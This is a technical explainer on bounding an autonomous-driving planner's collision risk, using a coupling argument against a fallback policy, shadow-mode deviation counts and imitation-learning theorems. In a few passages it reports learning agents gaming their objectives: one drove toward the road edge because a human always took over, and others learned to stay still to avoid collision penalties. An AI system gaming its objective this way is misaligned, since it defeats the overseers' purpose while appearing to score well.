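# Bounding a self-driving planner's collision risk without a model of other road users

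## Why bound a planner's risk without predicting other road users?

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional self-driving design as a pipeline: perception locates the objects around the car, prediction estimates where the moving ones will go, planning chooses the car's path, and control turns that path into steering and braking. The planner is the software that chooses the car's next movements from sensor data. It may output steering and throttle commands, a series of waypoints or a whole trajectory. In newer "end-to-end" designs, engineers train the planner together with the other stages as one learned system.

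A planner's internal design matters little for bounding its risk, as long as it is a policy. A policy is any rule that maps what the car has observed so far to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Both "brake when the gap falls below two seconds" and a large neural network are policies.

Collision risk is the probability that an episode, a stretch of driving of fixed length, contains a collision. Each episode is divided into T decision steps, so a ten-second episode with ten decisions a second has T = 100. A team can only estimate this probability by counting collisions, so any bound on it comes with a confidence level. For example, a team that records 1,000 independent episodes without a collision can state with 95% confidence that the collision risk is below 0.3%. The 95% means that if many teams repeated this procedure, it would give a true bound at least 95% of the time. *Trajectory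 Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026), a work on autonomous racing with uncertain tyre grip, also separates risk from confidence. The designer sets an allowed probability of failure, and an exact binomial bound on test runs gives the confidence level.

### The argument from prediction

The usual way to bound collision risk begins with the other people on the road. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a report from the robotaxi company Waymo, define forecasting as predicting the likely future paths of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and planning as choosing a path for the car that suits those likely behaviours. A behaviour model is any assumption or learned predictor that supplies the forecast. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy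 Updates*, illustrate the step from forecast to guarantee with a car and a pedestrian:

1. The behaviour model predicts one path for the pedestrian, such as straight on along the pavement.
2. Engineers compare such predictions with recorded paths and choose a radius r large enough that a share 1 − δ of real pedestrians stay within r of the predicted position throughout. (The method here is conformal prediction, a statistical technique for calibrating prediction regions.) The result is a tube around the predicted path.
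3. The planner accepts only plans that keep a safety margin from every point of the tube, at every step.
4. A collision therefore requires the pedestrian to leave the tube, which happens with probability at most δ.

In symbols, with Y for the pedestrian's real path and C for the tube:

P(collision) ≤ P(Y leaves C) ≤ δ

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proves the same thing for a car that replans continually. The proof assumes that the regions are valid and that the planner finds an acceptable plan at every step.

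The first inequality follows from geometry, but the second is a factual claim about how people move. No later stage of the pipeline checks that claim, because the planner takes the tube as given. If pedestrians leave the tube with probability δ′, the argument only bounds the collision risk by δ′. For example, if a car is designed for one failure in a million but its behaviour model understates the probability of rare movements by a factor of a thousand, the actual guarantee is one in a thousand.

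Such errors can overstate or understate the risk. *CoSel* (2026) selects among candidate paths by their predicted chance of collision. In simulated towns new to its predictor, a predicted risk of 0.35 corresponded to an observed collision frequency of 0.24, so the predictor overestimated the risk. Rahaman and colleagues simulated a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents, then changed the agents' speeds and destinations. After the change, a planner often violated the safety constraint when it used regions calibrated on the original traffic and could not replan.

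A harder problem arises when people react to the car. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching vehicle, and used a predictor that ignored this reaction. The tube was meant to contain the pedestrian 90% of the time, but when it was calibrated once and never updated, the share fell to nearly zero. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, notes that most planners of this kind assume that such reactions don't happen. A pedestrian can leave the tube without being hit, and replanning prevented many collisions in the corridor simulation. But the guarantee no longer holds, even if the car avoids collisions by replanning.

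### Rare behaviour and the 10⁻⁸ threshold

*Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) argues that safety-critical driving needs guarantees with a probability of failure, δ, below 10⁻⁸, and that learned models of human movement cannot provide them.

They justify the threshold by calculating how often violations would occur. Suppose a car is safe with probability 1 − δ over each ten-second planning horizon. With δ = 0.001, a violation occurs once in a thousand horizons, or about every three hours of driving. From US national crash statistics, they estimate that the equivalent δ for human drivers is below 10⁻⁷. With δ = 10⁻⁸, a violation occurs about once in 278,000 hours.

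The human crash rate is a little higher in more recent data. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers and 1.28 for Waymo's cars. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, those rates come to roughly 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per ten seconds. The results depend on average speed and on which crashes are counted, so 10⁻⁸ is better read as "clearly safer than people" than as a precise requirement. It is still far below the values used in planning research. Cheng and colleagues searched the literature for the lowest δ used with each kind of model and found none under 0.001.

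They then tested the models on highD, a dataset of vehicle paths that drones recorded above German motorways. They cut the recordings into ten-second trajectories and had each model predict bounds on the last eight seconds, using the first two seconds and the surrounding traffic as context. They deliberately made the conditions easy, so the resulting errors are a best case. Every test trajectory had close equivalents in the training data, within two feet over the first two seconds, so none of the situations were unfamiliar. The models also received the lane each driver was heading for. A prediction had to hold for only two seconds, because they assumed a real car would replan by then.

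| Model of human movement | Lowest δ in earlier planning work | What happened at low δ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian: a bell curve around a predicted path | 0.001 | Roughly valid down to 0.01 on highD, highly inaccurate below; mixtures of two to four Gaussians did no better |
| Noisily rational driver: near-optimal choices under some reward | 0.01 | Reduces to the Gaussian in this setting, with the same errors |
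| Quantile regression: the smallest tube around a share 1 − δ of recorded paths | 0.05 | Better than the Gaussian above 0.1, then deteriorates fast |
| Scenario optimisation: a tube around all sampled paths | 0.01 | Cautious (about 5% of paths outside, against 14% expected), but 40,000 trajectories reach only about 10⁻⁴ |
| Hidden Markov model: infers an intention, such as yielding | 0.01 | In a synthetic test with uniform data, no observation settled the intention at 10⁻⁸ |
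| Generative network: samples possible paths | No explicit guarantee | At 0.05 seconds a sample, the 10⁸ samples needed take about 58 days |

The models often misjudged the probability of rare events by several orders of magnitude. A Gaussian tube wide enough for δ of about 10⁻⁷ also extended into the neighbouring lanes, because drivers very occasionally swerve, and a planner that stayed out of the tube could hardly drive alongside another car.

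Synthetic data helped explain why the Gaussian model failed. The researchers drew 10,000 training points from a known distribution, fitted a Gaussian, and checked it against ten million new points from the same distribution. The fit was very good on Gaussian data. When they added uniform noise, the fitted bounds became far too cautious. With non-uniform noise, violations were about ten times as frequent as the model implied, and more training data did not help. The error comes from the assumed shape of the distribution, because the tail depends entirely on that shape and most of the data barely tests it.

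Quantile regression assumes no shape, so more data should improve it. It does, but slowly. With a million synthetic training points, its bounds were accurate down to δ of about 0.001. On highD the smallest δ at which the bounds remained accurate shrank in almost exact inverse proportion to the amount of data (r² = 0.995). Projected to 10⁻⁸, that line calls for trillions of kilometres of recorded driving; all the cars and trucks in the United States together covered about five trillion in 2018. A known result in learning theory points the same way. To hold the probability of error to δ, a learner with model M needs a number of examples N of at least the order

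N = Ω( (1/δ) ln(1/δ) + VCdim(M)/δ )

where VCdim(M) measures how flexible the model is. Each tenfold cut in δ costs at least ten times the data. The theorem concerns the worst case over possible distributions, which leaves one way out: correct knowledge about people that does not come from the data.

Engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining independent modules, none of which is that reliable alone. Cheng and colleagues accept this approach for sensors but reject it for predictions of human behaviour, because they see no good reason to assume that the failures of those predictions are independent.

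They proposed using prior knowledge in the form of assume-guarantee contracts. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) explains that a component will satisfy the "guarantee" part of its contract if its surroundings satisfy the "assume" part. In the 2021 example, a driver may not pretend to yield to a merging vehicle and then speed up to hit it. Because the contract rules out rare behaviour like this, there is no need to estimate it. The proposal drew on *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), in which Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray argued that self-driving cars would be far more predictable to one another if they shared a behavioural contract. In *Rules of the Road* (2020), Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues worked out a full protocol and proved it safe under all traffic conditions, provided that every agent follows it. That condition is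 the weak point on public roads, where most drivers are human and some break rules.

### What has changed since 2021

Failure thresholds have not come down much. *SafePath* (2025), a driving planner built on a language model, was tested at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, and both the corridor and the pedestrian simulations described above used 0.1. These settings are sensible for comparing methods, but they are about seven orders of magnitude above the target for road safety.

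Driving data has grown enormously, but not to the scale of the projection. Baniodeh and colleagues trained on 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) without a human driver through June 2026, which is more than 2,000 times short of a single trillion kilometres. Mileage somewhat understates the amount of data, since a car's sensors record many other road users at once. But even if that made each kilometre count a hundredfold, the total would be more than twenty times short.

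Prediction has clearly improved. Baniodeh and colleagues found that their model's error falls as a power law of the computing power used for training, and that driving in simulation improves along with it. These are mostly gains on average, but a guarantee at 10⁻⁸ depends on rare cases. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read, from the internal values of driving networks, where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. More training data helped the networks disregard irrelevant vehicles, but in near-collisions the information about the critical vehicle often appeared too late. Correcting a mistaken prediction inside the network usually made the plan safer. The study shows that good average scores can coexist with poor prediction in near-collisions, but the finding is weak evidence of how often a robotaxi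 makes the same mistake, because these were research models far smaller than a commercial system.

The crash rates above suggest that cars that rely on prediction drive well. The 2021 objection was to the guarantee, and it still holds, because a good road record is evidence about the whole car and does not validate the tube that a proof relies on.

### Comparing the planner with a fallback policy

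The alternative is to leave other road users unmodelled and compare the planner's actions with those of a fallback policy, such as controlled braking, a rule-based driver, or the previous software release. The planner deviates when its action differs from the one the fallback policy would take in the same situation, and the deviation rate is the share of episodes with at least one deviation. If the fallback policy collides in at most 1 episode per million and the planner deviates in at most 10 per million, then the planner collides in at most 11 per million, because in an episode without a deviation the car does exactly what it would have done under the fallback policy.

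Suppose a new learned planner is merging onto a motorway, and the fallback is a cautious rule-based driver that joins only when the gap is at least four seconds long and otherwise slows down on the slip road. On most merges the gap is either ample or far too short, and the two choose the same action throughout. But on one merge the gap is three seconds, and the planner would accelerate into it while the fallback would brake. This episode counts as a deviation whether or not the merge would have gone well, so recording it doesn't require estimating whether the lorry behind would have made room.

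The planner also does not have to control the car. In shadow mode, it runs on live data and the system logs its choices while another policy, here the fallback, drives. Until the first disagreement, the car does exactly what the planner would have done, so the planner faces the same traffic as if it were driving. After that, the car follows the fallback's choice, and what the planner would have encountered is unknown. The count therefore covers episodes with at least one deviation and ignores later deviations in the same episode.

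The bound is conservative because it counts every deviation from the fallback as a possible collision, including the many that would be harmless or even improvements. A planner that disagrees with its fallback on one in ten merges therefore gets a bound of at least 10%.

The bound still depends on assumptions, even though it needs no model of other road users. The logged episodes have to represent the driving that the bound is meant to cover, so a deviation rate measured on dry motorways can't be used to bound risk in snow. Other road users must also meet what this report calls the no-foreknowledge condition: they respond to what the car has done so far, and not to which software it runs or what it will do next. They may respond in any way, so the reacting pedestrian is not a problem for the bound. But if the car showed a special light only when the new planner was driving, and people cut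 in more boldly on seeing it, the comparison would be invalid even before the first deviation.

The fallback's own risk figure also needs a source. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), a planner proceeds with an ambitious manoeuvre only if a safe fallback trajectory will still exist one step later. The safety argument requires the calculation to cover every position that other road users could reach, but in practice the calculation uses the traffic rules to limit those positions. It may therefore leave out the position of a driver who runs a red light. Counting deviations adds no new assumption about that driver, but a bound that starts from such a fallback still relies on the assumption that other road users follow those rules.

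## How does a deviation rate bound collision risk?

A planner's collision risk is at most the fallback policy's risk plus the deviation rate. This bound comes from a coupling argument, a standard way of comparing two random processes in probability theory. Coupling means running both processes with the same chance events and finding when they first differ.

### Two runs through the same episode

Suppose the same episode happens twice, once with the fallback policy driving the car and once with the planner. Everything random is the same in both runs, including the starting positions, the sensor noise and whether a cyclist happens to look up.

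Other road users need more care, because they react to the car. Suppose that each of them has a list of instructions, complete before the episode begins, for everything the car might do. One driver's list might include "if the car has slowed by second 12, pull out; if not, wait". The lists can be as long and as odd as necessary. They can also cover random whims, because a whim is just an instruction that chance wrote in advance. Both runs use the same lists, and they unfold as follows:

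1. Both runs start in the same situation, so the planner and the fallback policy receive the same observations.
2. If the planner chooses the same action as the fallback, the car makes the same movement in both runs.
3. The other road users have now seen the car do the same things in both runs. They follow the same lists, so they also make the same movements, and the next observations match as well.
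4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the planner's action first differs from the fallback's. If that never happens in the T decision steps, the two runs are identical from start to finish.

So if the planner collides in an episode without a deviation, the fallback collides in it too. Write C_planner for a collision in the run where the planner drives, C_fallback for a collision in the run where the fallback drives, and D for at least one deviation. Then

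P(C_planner) ≤ P(C_fallback or D) ≤ P(C_fallback) + P(D)

The first inequality is the coupling argument. The second holds because adding two probabilities counts any overlap twice.

The argument also works in the other direction. If the fallback collides in an episode without a deviation, the planner collides in it as well, so

P(C_fallback and no D) ≤ P(C_planner)

A planner that deviates in 10 episodes per million can therefore prevent at most 10 of the fallback's collisions per million episodes. A low deviation rate means the planner can't be much safer or much riskier than the fallback.

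### One count, made before the planner drives

The quantity P(C_fallback or D) depends only on what happens when the fallback drives, so a team can measure it in shadow mode, before the planner ever controls a car. The team marks an episode if the planner's logged action differs from the fallback's at any step or if the car collides. The share of marked episodes estimates the bound.

This single count gives a tighter bound than two separate ones. Suppose the last software release collides in 5 of 10,000 episodes, and an update changes the car's behaviour in exactly those 5. Adding the collision rate to the deviation rate gives a bound of 10 in 10,000, double the last release's collision rate. The single count includes each of the five episodes only once and gives 5 in 10,000, so an update that changes behaviour only in episodes that already ended in a collision does not raise the bound. The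 single count also has a statistical advantage, because it needs only one allowance for an unlucky sample.

The deviation rate has to be measured per episode, since a rate per step is not very informative by itself. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) tested a safety filter for adaptive cruise control, the system that keeps a car at a distance from the vehicle ahead. The filter used an emergency fallback on 1,224 of 90,000 steps, or 1.36%. The test had 180 episodes, or 500 steps per episode if all were equally long. The fallback steps could then have occurred in as few as three episodes, under 2% of the total, or in all 180. A variant of the filter used its fallback about as often, on 1.41% of steps, but 170 of its 180 episodes were safe, compared with 149 for the original.

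The deviation rate cannot exceed the per-step rate multiplied by T. For the cruise control test, that limit is 500 × 1.36%, or 680%, which is too high to be useful. A one-minute episode with ten decisions a second has T = 600, so the planner would have to deviate on fewer than 1 step in 600,000 to bring the limit below 0.1%.

### Published versions of the argument

The closest published match comes from research on learning agents in general. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, study an agent that learns by trial and error with a backup policy at its side. Whenever the agent proposes an action from a forbidden set, the backup policy acts instead. They call the combination a shielded policy, and they prove that over any number of steps

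P(agent alone becomes unsafe) ≤ P(shielded agent becomes unsafe) + P(agent alone proposes a forbidden action)

The proof compares the probabilities of whole trajectories. Along a trajectory without forbidden actions, the shielded agent takes each action at least as often as the agent alone would, so it also reaches any accident on that trajectory at least as often. If the forbidden set contains every action except the one the backup policy would take, the shielded agent behaves exactly like the backup policy, and the lemma's bound becomes the sum of fallback risk and deviation rate.

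Wagener and colleagues use a smaller forbidden set, which contains an action only if its estimated danger exceeds that of the backup policy by more than a threshold. This excludes many harmless disagreements from the count, which would make the bound much less conservative. But the other term in the bound is then the risk of the shielded agent, which a team can't measure from a record of the backup policy's driving. On a road, the team would have to either trust a danger estimate that depends on how other drivers react, or let the shielded planner drive and count its collisions.

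They also used the lemma to design a training method. The training episode ends with a penalty of −1 as soon as the agent proposes a forbidden action, so an agent that scores well rarely proposes one. If the agent's score is ε below the best possible score, removing the shield raises its risk by at most ε. They tested the method on simulated robots. One task rewards a robot for moving fast along a circle of radius 5 but requires it to stay within 2.5 of the centre line, so most of the highest-reward path is off limits. The agents broke the safety constraints far less often during training than agents trained with standard safe-learning methods, and afterwards they could run safely without the shield. However, the method may reduce performance in proportion to how often the best policy would have triggered the shield.

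Theorems written for driving tend to bound something else, namely the risk of a planner while a guardian still watches over it. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, let a person supervise a learning agent in a driving simulator, with hands on the wheel, and take over when danger approached. Let V be the expected number of failures, with each later step weighted less by a factor γ. Their theorem states

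V ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) × [ε + κ + γε²K′/(1 − γ)]

Here ε is the highest probability, at any step, that the human's own action is unsafe. κ limits how often the human lets an unsafe action through, and K′ measures how wide a range of actions the human tolerates. With γ = 0.99, as in their experiments, and illustrative values of ε = κ = 0.0001 and K′ = 1, the bound is about 0.02. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021), by the same group, gives an earlier version of the bound with a trained expert policy as the guardian, and *HAIM-DRL* (2024) makes much the same assumptions about a human guardian.

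None of this bounds the planner's risk when it drives without the guardian. In one experiment, Li and colleagues removed the part of the training that discourages takeovers. The agent learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road, because the human always stepped in. When tested without the human, it never reached its destination.

Their full method did much better, although the headline comparison overstates the improvement. The supervised agent had about 30 safety violations in training, while the most competitive unsupervised learner had about 2,768. But the supervised agent trained for 30,000 steps and the other for a million, so its violation rate per step was only about 2.8 times lower. In tests without the human, the agent averaged 0.79 violations per episode, compared with 0.16 for the human expert. The human overrode the agent on 28% of training steps. At that rate, almost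 every episode would probably contain a deviation, so a bound from counting deviations would be worthless.

In general, a new policy's risk is at most that of a reference policy plus a penalty that grows with the distance between the two. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) credits this principle to a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford. The deviation rate is one such distance. Ratios of action probabilities are another, and they can suit planners that deviate often.

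### Planners that choose at random or on a continuous scale

The four steps above assume that each policy has one action in each situation, but some policies choose at random among several. Suppose that in some situation the fallback brakes with probability 0.9 and coasts with probability 0.1, while the planner brakes with probability 0.7 and coasts with probability 0.3. If they choose independently, they disagree 34% of the time. That figure overstates how much the policies differ, since two copies of the fallback, also choosing independently, would disagree 18% of the time.

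The solution is to let both policies use the same random number between 0 and 1. The fallback brakes if the number is below 0.9, and the planner brakes if it is below 0.7. They now disagree only if it falls between 0.7 and 0.9, which happens 20% of the time. No other way of linking the two draws does better. This minimum is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, and the general formula is

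TV = ½ × Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that the two policies give to action a, and the sum runs over all actions. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), a work on training methods for learning agents, uses the same device in a proof about policy updates. It links two policies so that they disagree with probability at most α in any state, and generates both trajectories from the same random seed.

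A team can calculate the bound from a shadow-mode log if the log contains the probabilities as well as the actions:

1. At each step, take the action that the fallback actually chose. Divide the planner's probability for that action by the fallback's, and replace the result with 1 if it is higher than 1.
2. Multiply these numbers over the whole episode to get W.
3. Score the episode as 1 if the car collided and as 1 − W if it did not.
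4. Average the scores over all episodes.

In the example, W is 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 if the fallback brakes and 1 if it coasts. The average shortfall from 1 is 0.9 × 0.22, which gives the 20% again. The method works because the planner's probability of producing any given safe episode, exactly as logged, is at least W times the fallback's. The other road users contribute the same factor to both probabilities, so the method doesn't require knowing it. For deterministic policies, W is either 0 or 1, and the scores reduce to a count of marked episodes.

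Continuous commands cause a related difficulty. Two programs will almost never output exactly the same steering angle, so a literal count would mark every episode. The team can fix this by changing the planner so that the car executes the fallback's command whenever the planner's own command is within a small tolerance of it. The bound then holds exactly for the modified planner, provided that the team deploys that version and keeps the fallback running on board. Ignoring small differences in the log instead would break the argument, because small steering differences add up and after a few seconds the two runs may no longer match.

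### Where the assumptions enter

In step 3 of the coupling argument, the no-foreknowledge condition limits what the instruction lists may refer to. If a driver's list included "when the new planner is in charge, cut in", the two runs could differ before any deviation, and the planner could collide in an episode that the team had not marked.

Other work makes similar assumptions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), a theoretical paper on agents that learn by copying a demonstrator, assumes a "fair" environment, which responds to an action in the same way regardless of who selected it. Under this assumption, it bounds the probability of a bad event under the imitator in terms of its probability under the demonstrator. Wagener and colleagues build the assumption into their model of the world, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

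The condition covers the car as well as the people around it. The brakes and tyres must respond the same way whichever software is in control. Timing also matters, because if the planner needs a twentieth of a second longer than the fallback to compute the same braking command, the car brakes later and the two runs diverge even though no deviation is recorded.

The argument holds for each episode in the log without any statistics. Episodes need to come from the same distribution only when the count from the log is turned into a probability for future driving. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) has the same requirement for a bound based on action probabilities. Its bound can be computed without knowing how episodes start or how situations develop, but both must follow the same probabilities under the old policy and the new one.

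This assumption can fail when a team cuts long drives into short episodes of, say, a minute, because the situation at the start of each minute depends on how the car drove in the minute before. A planner that tends to follow more closely than the fallback would begin more of its minutes right behind a lorry, and the shadow-mode log would contain too few such starts. Counting each whole trip, from one parking space to the next, as an episode avoids the problem, but it leaves fewer, longer episodes, each with more opportunities to deviate.

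To mark episodes correctly, the team needs a log of the action the fallback took and the action the planner would have taken from the same observations at the same moment. Marking an episode that had no deviation only raises the bound, but missing a deviation can make it false, so it is safest to mark every episode with an incomplete log. The confidence level also requires the episodes to be independent, or close to it.

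The argument does not require other road users to be rational. One driver may be drunk, and another may dislike self-driving cars and brake sharply in front of them. A hostile driver may choose each move to do the most harm, as long as the choice depends only on what the car has done so far. Drivers need not act independently either, since a single chance event, such as a football result, can affect everyone's lists at once. A list may also include running a red light. All such behaviour can raise the fallback's collision rate, and therefore the bound, but the bound still holds.

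Prinster and colleagues describe the same advantage in their work on language models and molecule design. An agent knows how often each candidate policy would choose an action, even though it does not know how the world will respond. If the world responds to each action in the same way under every policy, the policies differ only in how often they choose each action.

### Forty marked episodes in ten thousand

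Suppose a team logs 10,000 one-minute episodes in shadow mode. The fallback never collides, and the planner would have deviated in 40 episodes. The observed deviation rate is 0.0040 per episode, and its upper limit at 95% confidence is about 0.0052. Cloete and colleagues use this kind of limit to measure the risk of their starting policy from the number of violations in N recorded trajectories.

Using a single count gives a tighter limit here, even though no episode contains both a collision and a deviation. With two separate counts, the team would need 97.5% confidence in each limit to be 95% sure of both. The limits would be about 0.0054 for deviations and 0.0004 for collisions, or 0.0058 in total.

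At 30 miles an hour, a one-minute episode covers half a mile, so a risk of 0.0052 per episode is one collision in about 192 episodes, or 96 miles. Human drivers crash about once in 246,000 miles, by the rate TechSpot reported, so the guaranteed limit is about 2,600 times the human crash rate. Cheng and colleagues proposed a threshold of 10⁻⁸ per ten seconds, or 6 × 10⁻⁸ per minute, and 0.0052 is almost 90,000 times that.

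The result is therefore far too weak as an absolute guarantee to justify putting the planner on the road. Most of the weakness comes from the 40 deviations. With no deviations, the limit would have been 0.0003, or one collision in about 1,700 miles, and the rest of the gap would be due to the small sample.

All 40 deviations may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the planner crashes. Engineers can also use the log to review every situation in which the planner would first have departed from the fallback. These situations all fall within 40 of the 10,000 minutes (about 167 hours) of driving, so engineers can watch them in an afternoon.

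### Choosing the fallback

The bound can be exact. Suppose the fallback is the last software release, which collides in 1 of every 10,000 episodes. The new release behaves identically except that it fails to brake when a barrier closes the road. Barriers appear in 3 of every 10,000 episodes, never in the ones where the old release collides. Every deviation ends in a crash, so the new release collides in exactly 4 of every 10,000 episodes. Because this planner is consistent with both the fallback's collision rate and the deviation rate, no analysis of those two figures alone could produce a tighter bound. That would require some information about what happens after a deviation.

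At the other extreme, suppose the fallback is "stay where you are". A parked car has very few collisions, so the fallback's own risk is low. But any planner that takes passengers anywhere deviates from the fallback on every trip, so the deviation rate is 100% and the bound is vacuous.

A planner could get a good bound against this fallback only by never moving, and learning agents sometimes learn to do this. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), a simulated car that had to cross an intersection stayed at its starting point when the collision penalty was −5. Li and colleagues saw the same behavior after they replaced their graded penalty for takeovers with a flat one. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends that developers publish the frequency of fallbacks alongside the collision rate, since a robot that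 is safe only because it constantly stops is not useful.

A fallback therefore needs a low, well-established risk of its own, and it has to drive so much like the planner that the two rarely disagree. These requirements are in tension. Emergency braking may meet the first but fails the second. A cautious rule-based driver is closer to a learned planner, but disagreements like those at the motorway merge can still account for most of the bound, however safe the rules are.

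The last release is usually the best reference policy. It has a driving record, and it already controls the cars, so the shadow-mode log comes from journeys that would happen anyway. It also tends to share most of its behaviour with its successor. Prinster and colleagues give an earlier deployment as a typical source of a safe reference policy. If an update changes what the car does in only 1 of 10,000 episodes, it adds at most 0.0001 to the previous release's collision risk. This favours small updates, because an entirely retrained planner may drive just as well as its predecessor and still differ from it on most trips.

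If a team runs ten candidate planners on the same log and chooses the one with the fewest deviations, the bound's 95% guarantee no longer holds, because that planner's low count is probably partly luck. Prinster and colleagues warn about the same bias in choosing the most ambitious policy that still looks safe. Teams can avoid it by choosing the planner on one log and calculating the bound on a fresh one.

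Bounds from successive releases add up. If each of 20 updates adds at most 0.0001, the twentieth release's collision risk is only certain to be within 0.002 of the original's, even if every update was an improvement. The total keeps growing until the current release has driven enough for the team to count its collisions directly and use that count as the new starting point.

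## What can be said when the planner deviates often?

A planner that deviates often gets a high collision bound. More shadow-mode driving won't lower it much, because counting deviations doesn't measure how often they end in collisions. Engineers can get a lower bound if they also know that rate, or if they limit how far the planner's action probabilities may differ from the fallback's.

### Weighting deviations by harm

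In an episode without a deviation, the planner collides exactly when the fallback does. All its other collisions happen in episodes with a deviation. If h is the probability that the planner collides in such an episode, then

P(C_planner) = P(C_fallback and no D) + P(D) × h ≤ P(C_fallback) + P(D) × h

With h = 1, the right-hand side is the basic bound. In the earlier log of 10,000 one-minute episodes, the planner deviated in 40 and the fallback never collided, which gave a limit of 0.0052. If the team also knows that at most one deviation in a hundred ends in a collision, the deviation term drops to about 0.00005 and the limit on the total drops to about 0.0004. Nearly all of the remaining limit comes from uncertainty about the fallback's own risk.

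Shadow mode cannot provide an estimate of h. In the earlier motorway merge, the planner would have accelerated but the fallback braked, so the log shows how the lorry driver responded to a car that braked. The log would be the same whether lorry drivers always made room for merging cars (h = 0) or never did (h close to 1).

The most direct way to measure h is to let the planner drive, but doing so would make the formula unnecessary. To observe 300 deviations at a rate of 0.004, the planner would have to drive about 75,000 episodes, or 1,250 hours. If none of the 300 ended in a collision, the team could put h below 1%. But 75,000 episodes without a collision would already show directly that the planner's risk is below 0.00004. Letting the fallback drive until the first disagreement and then handing over to the planner doesn't help either, because a car that does this behaves exactly like the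 planner.

Harm-weighting therefore saves effort only if a team can reproduce deviations without the uneventful driving in between. A test track allows this if hired drivers react as the public would. A simulator can replay 300 deviations in minutes, but its other drivers follow a behaviour model, which the method was meant to avoid. Errors in that model matter less here than in a proof based on prediction, because they affect only the second term. If h is 1% in the simulator but 10% in reality, the second term is 0.0005 instead of 0.00005, and it can never exceed the deviation rate.

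### Counting deviations per step

In an episode of T steps, the deviation rate per episode is at most Tε, where ε is the probability of a deviation at each step. This bound is often loose, but it helps when the team knows only ε. That is common in imitation learning, where engineers train one policy to copy another and the training software reports an error rate per decision.

The classic result on how such errors add up comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it for any cost between 0 and 1 per step, such as 1 for each step that a car spends outside its lane. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters, then

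J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost over T steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square informally. A learner that can't get back on track after a mistake pays for every remaining step. A first mistake at step 1 has probability ε and costs up to T, one at step 2 costs up to T − 1, and so on, which adds up to about T²ε/2. With ε = 0.00001 and T = 600, the car would spend up to 1.8 steps per episode outside its lane on average.

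The quadratic growth does occur in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite one, a prediction problem in which each output becomes the next input. For the same ε and T, their formula gives 1.8 expected errors, compared with 0.006 for a predictor that always received correct inputs.

Collision risk grows only with Tε, because an episode with a collision counts once, however early the mistake came. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives one formula that covers both collisions and costs that can recur at every step. Up to a constant factor, the learner's extra cost is at most R × T × ε, where R is the highest total cost an episode can have. R is 1 for collisions and T for recurring costs.

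They also prove that the horizon can drop out altogether. If engineers train a planner with the logarithmic loss, a standard training objective, on n recorded episodes of a deterministic expert, its extra cost is at most of the order of

R × log|Π| / n

where |Π| is the number of different policies that the planner's design could represent. This requires that one of those policies matches the expert exactly, and that the planner uses the same parameters at every step. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

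The theorem helps explain why imitation works better than T²ε suggests, but it can't certify a planner. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has log|Π| of about 22 million, so the theorem gives no useful limit on collision risk without tens of millions of episodes. By contrast, 3,000 fresh shadow-mode episodes without a deviation bound the deviation rate below 0.1%, regardless of the network's size.

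A more useful result for frequent deviations puts a price on each one. Let u be the most that a single deviating action can add to the expected cost if the expert takes over again at the next step. Ross and colleagues prove that

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

The proof compares a series of hybrid drivers. In the first, the expert drives throughout. In the second, the learner takes the first step and the expert takes the rest, and so on until the learner drives the whole episode. Each hybrid differs from the one before in a single step, and that step adds at most u when the learner and the expert disagree.

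Suppose a planner deviates on 1% of steps, and each deviation adds at most u = 10⁻⁸ to the collision risk. Over 600 steps, the deviations add at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ in total, even though the planner may deviate in nearly every episode. This total equals the threshold that Cheng and colleagues proposed, converted to one minute. A small u is plausible in open traffic, since an extra metre per second squared of acceleration for a tenth of a second moves the car only five millimetres further. But u must hold in every situation the planner reaches, including those where a pedestrian is already close, and its size depends on how other people respond.

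In this theorem, ε is the deviation rate in situations the learner reaches by its own driving, so it can't be measured from a shadow-mode log either. Ross and colleagues designed a training method, DAgger, to keep this rate low, and tested it on a racing game among other tasks. The learner drives, the expert labels each situation with the action it would have taken, and the learner trains on all the labels collected so far. Their guarantee for DAgger adds a constant to the uTε term. The constant is harmless when the bounded quantity runs into the hundreds, but not when it is a collision risk, which never exceeds 1. Shrinking the constant would take more rounds of training.

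### What a supervisor's error rates can bound

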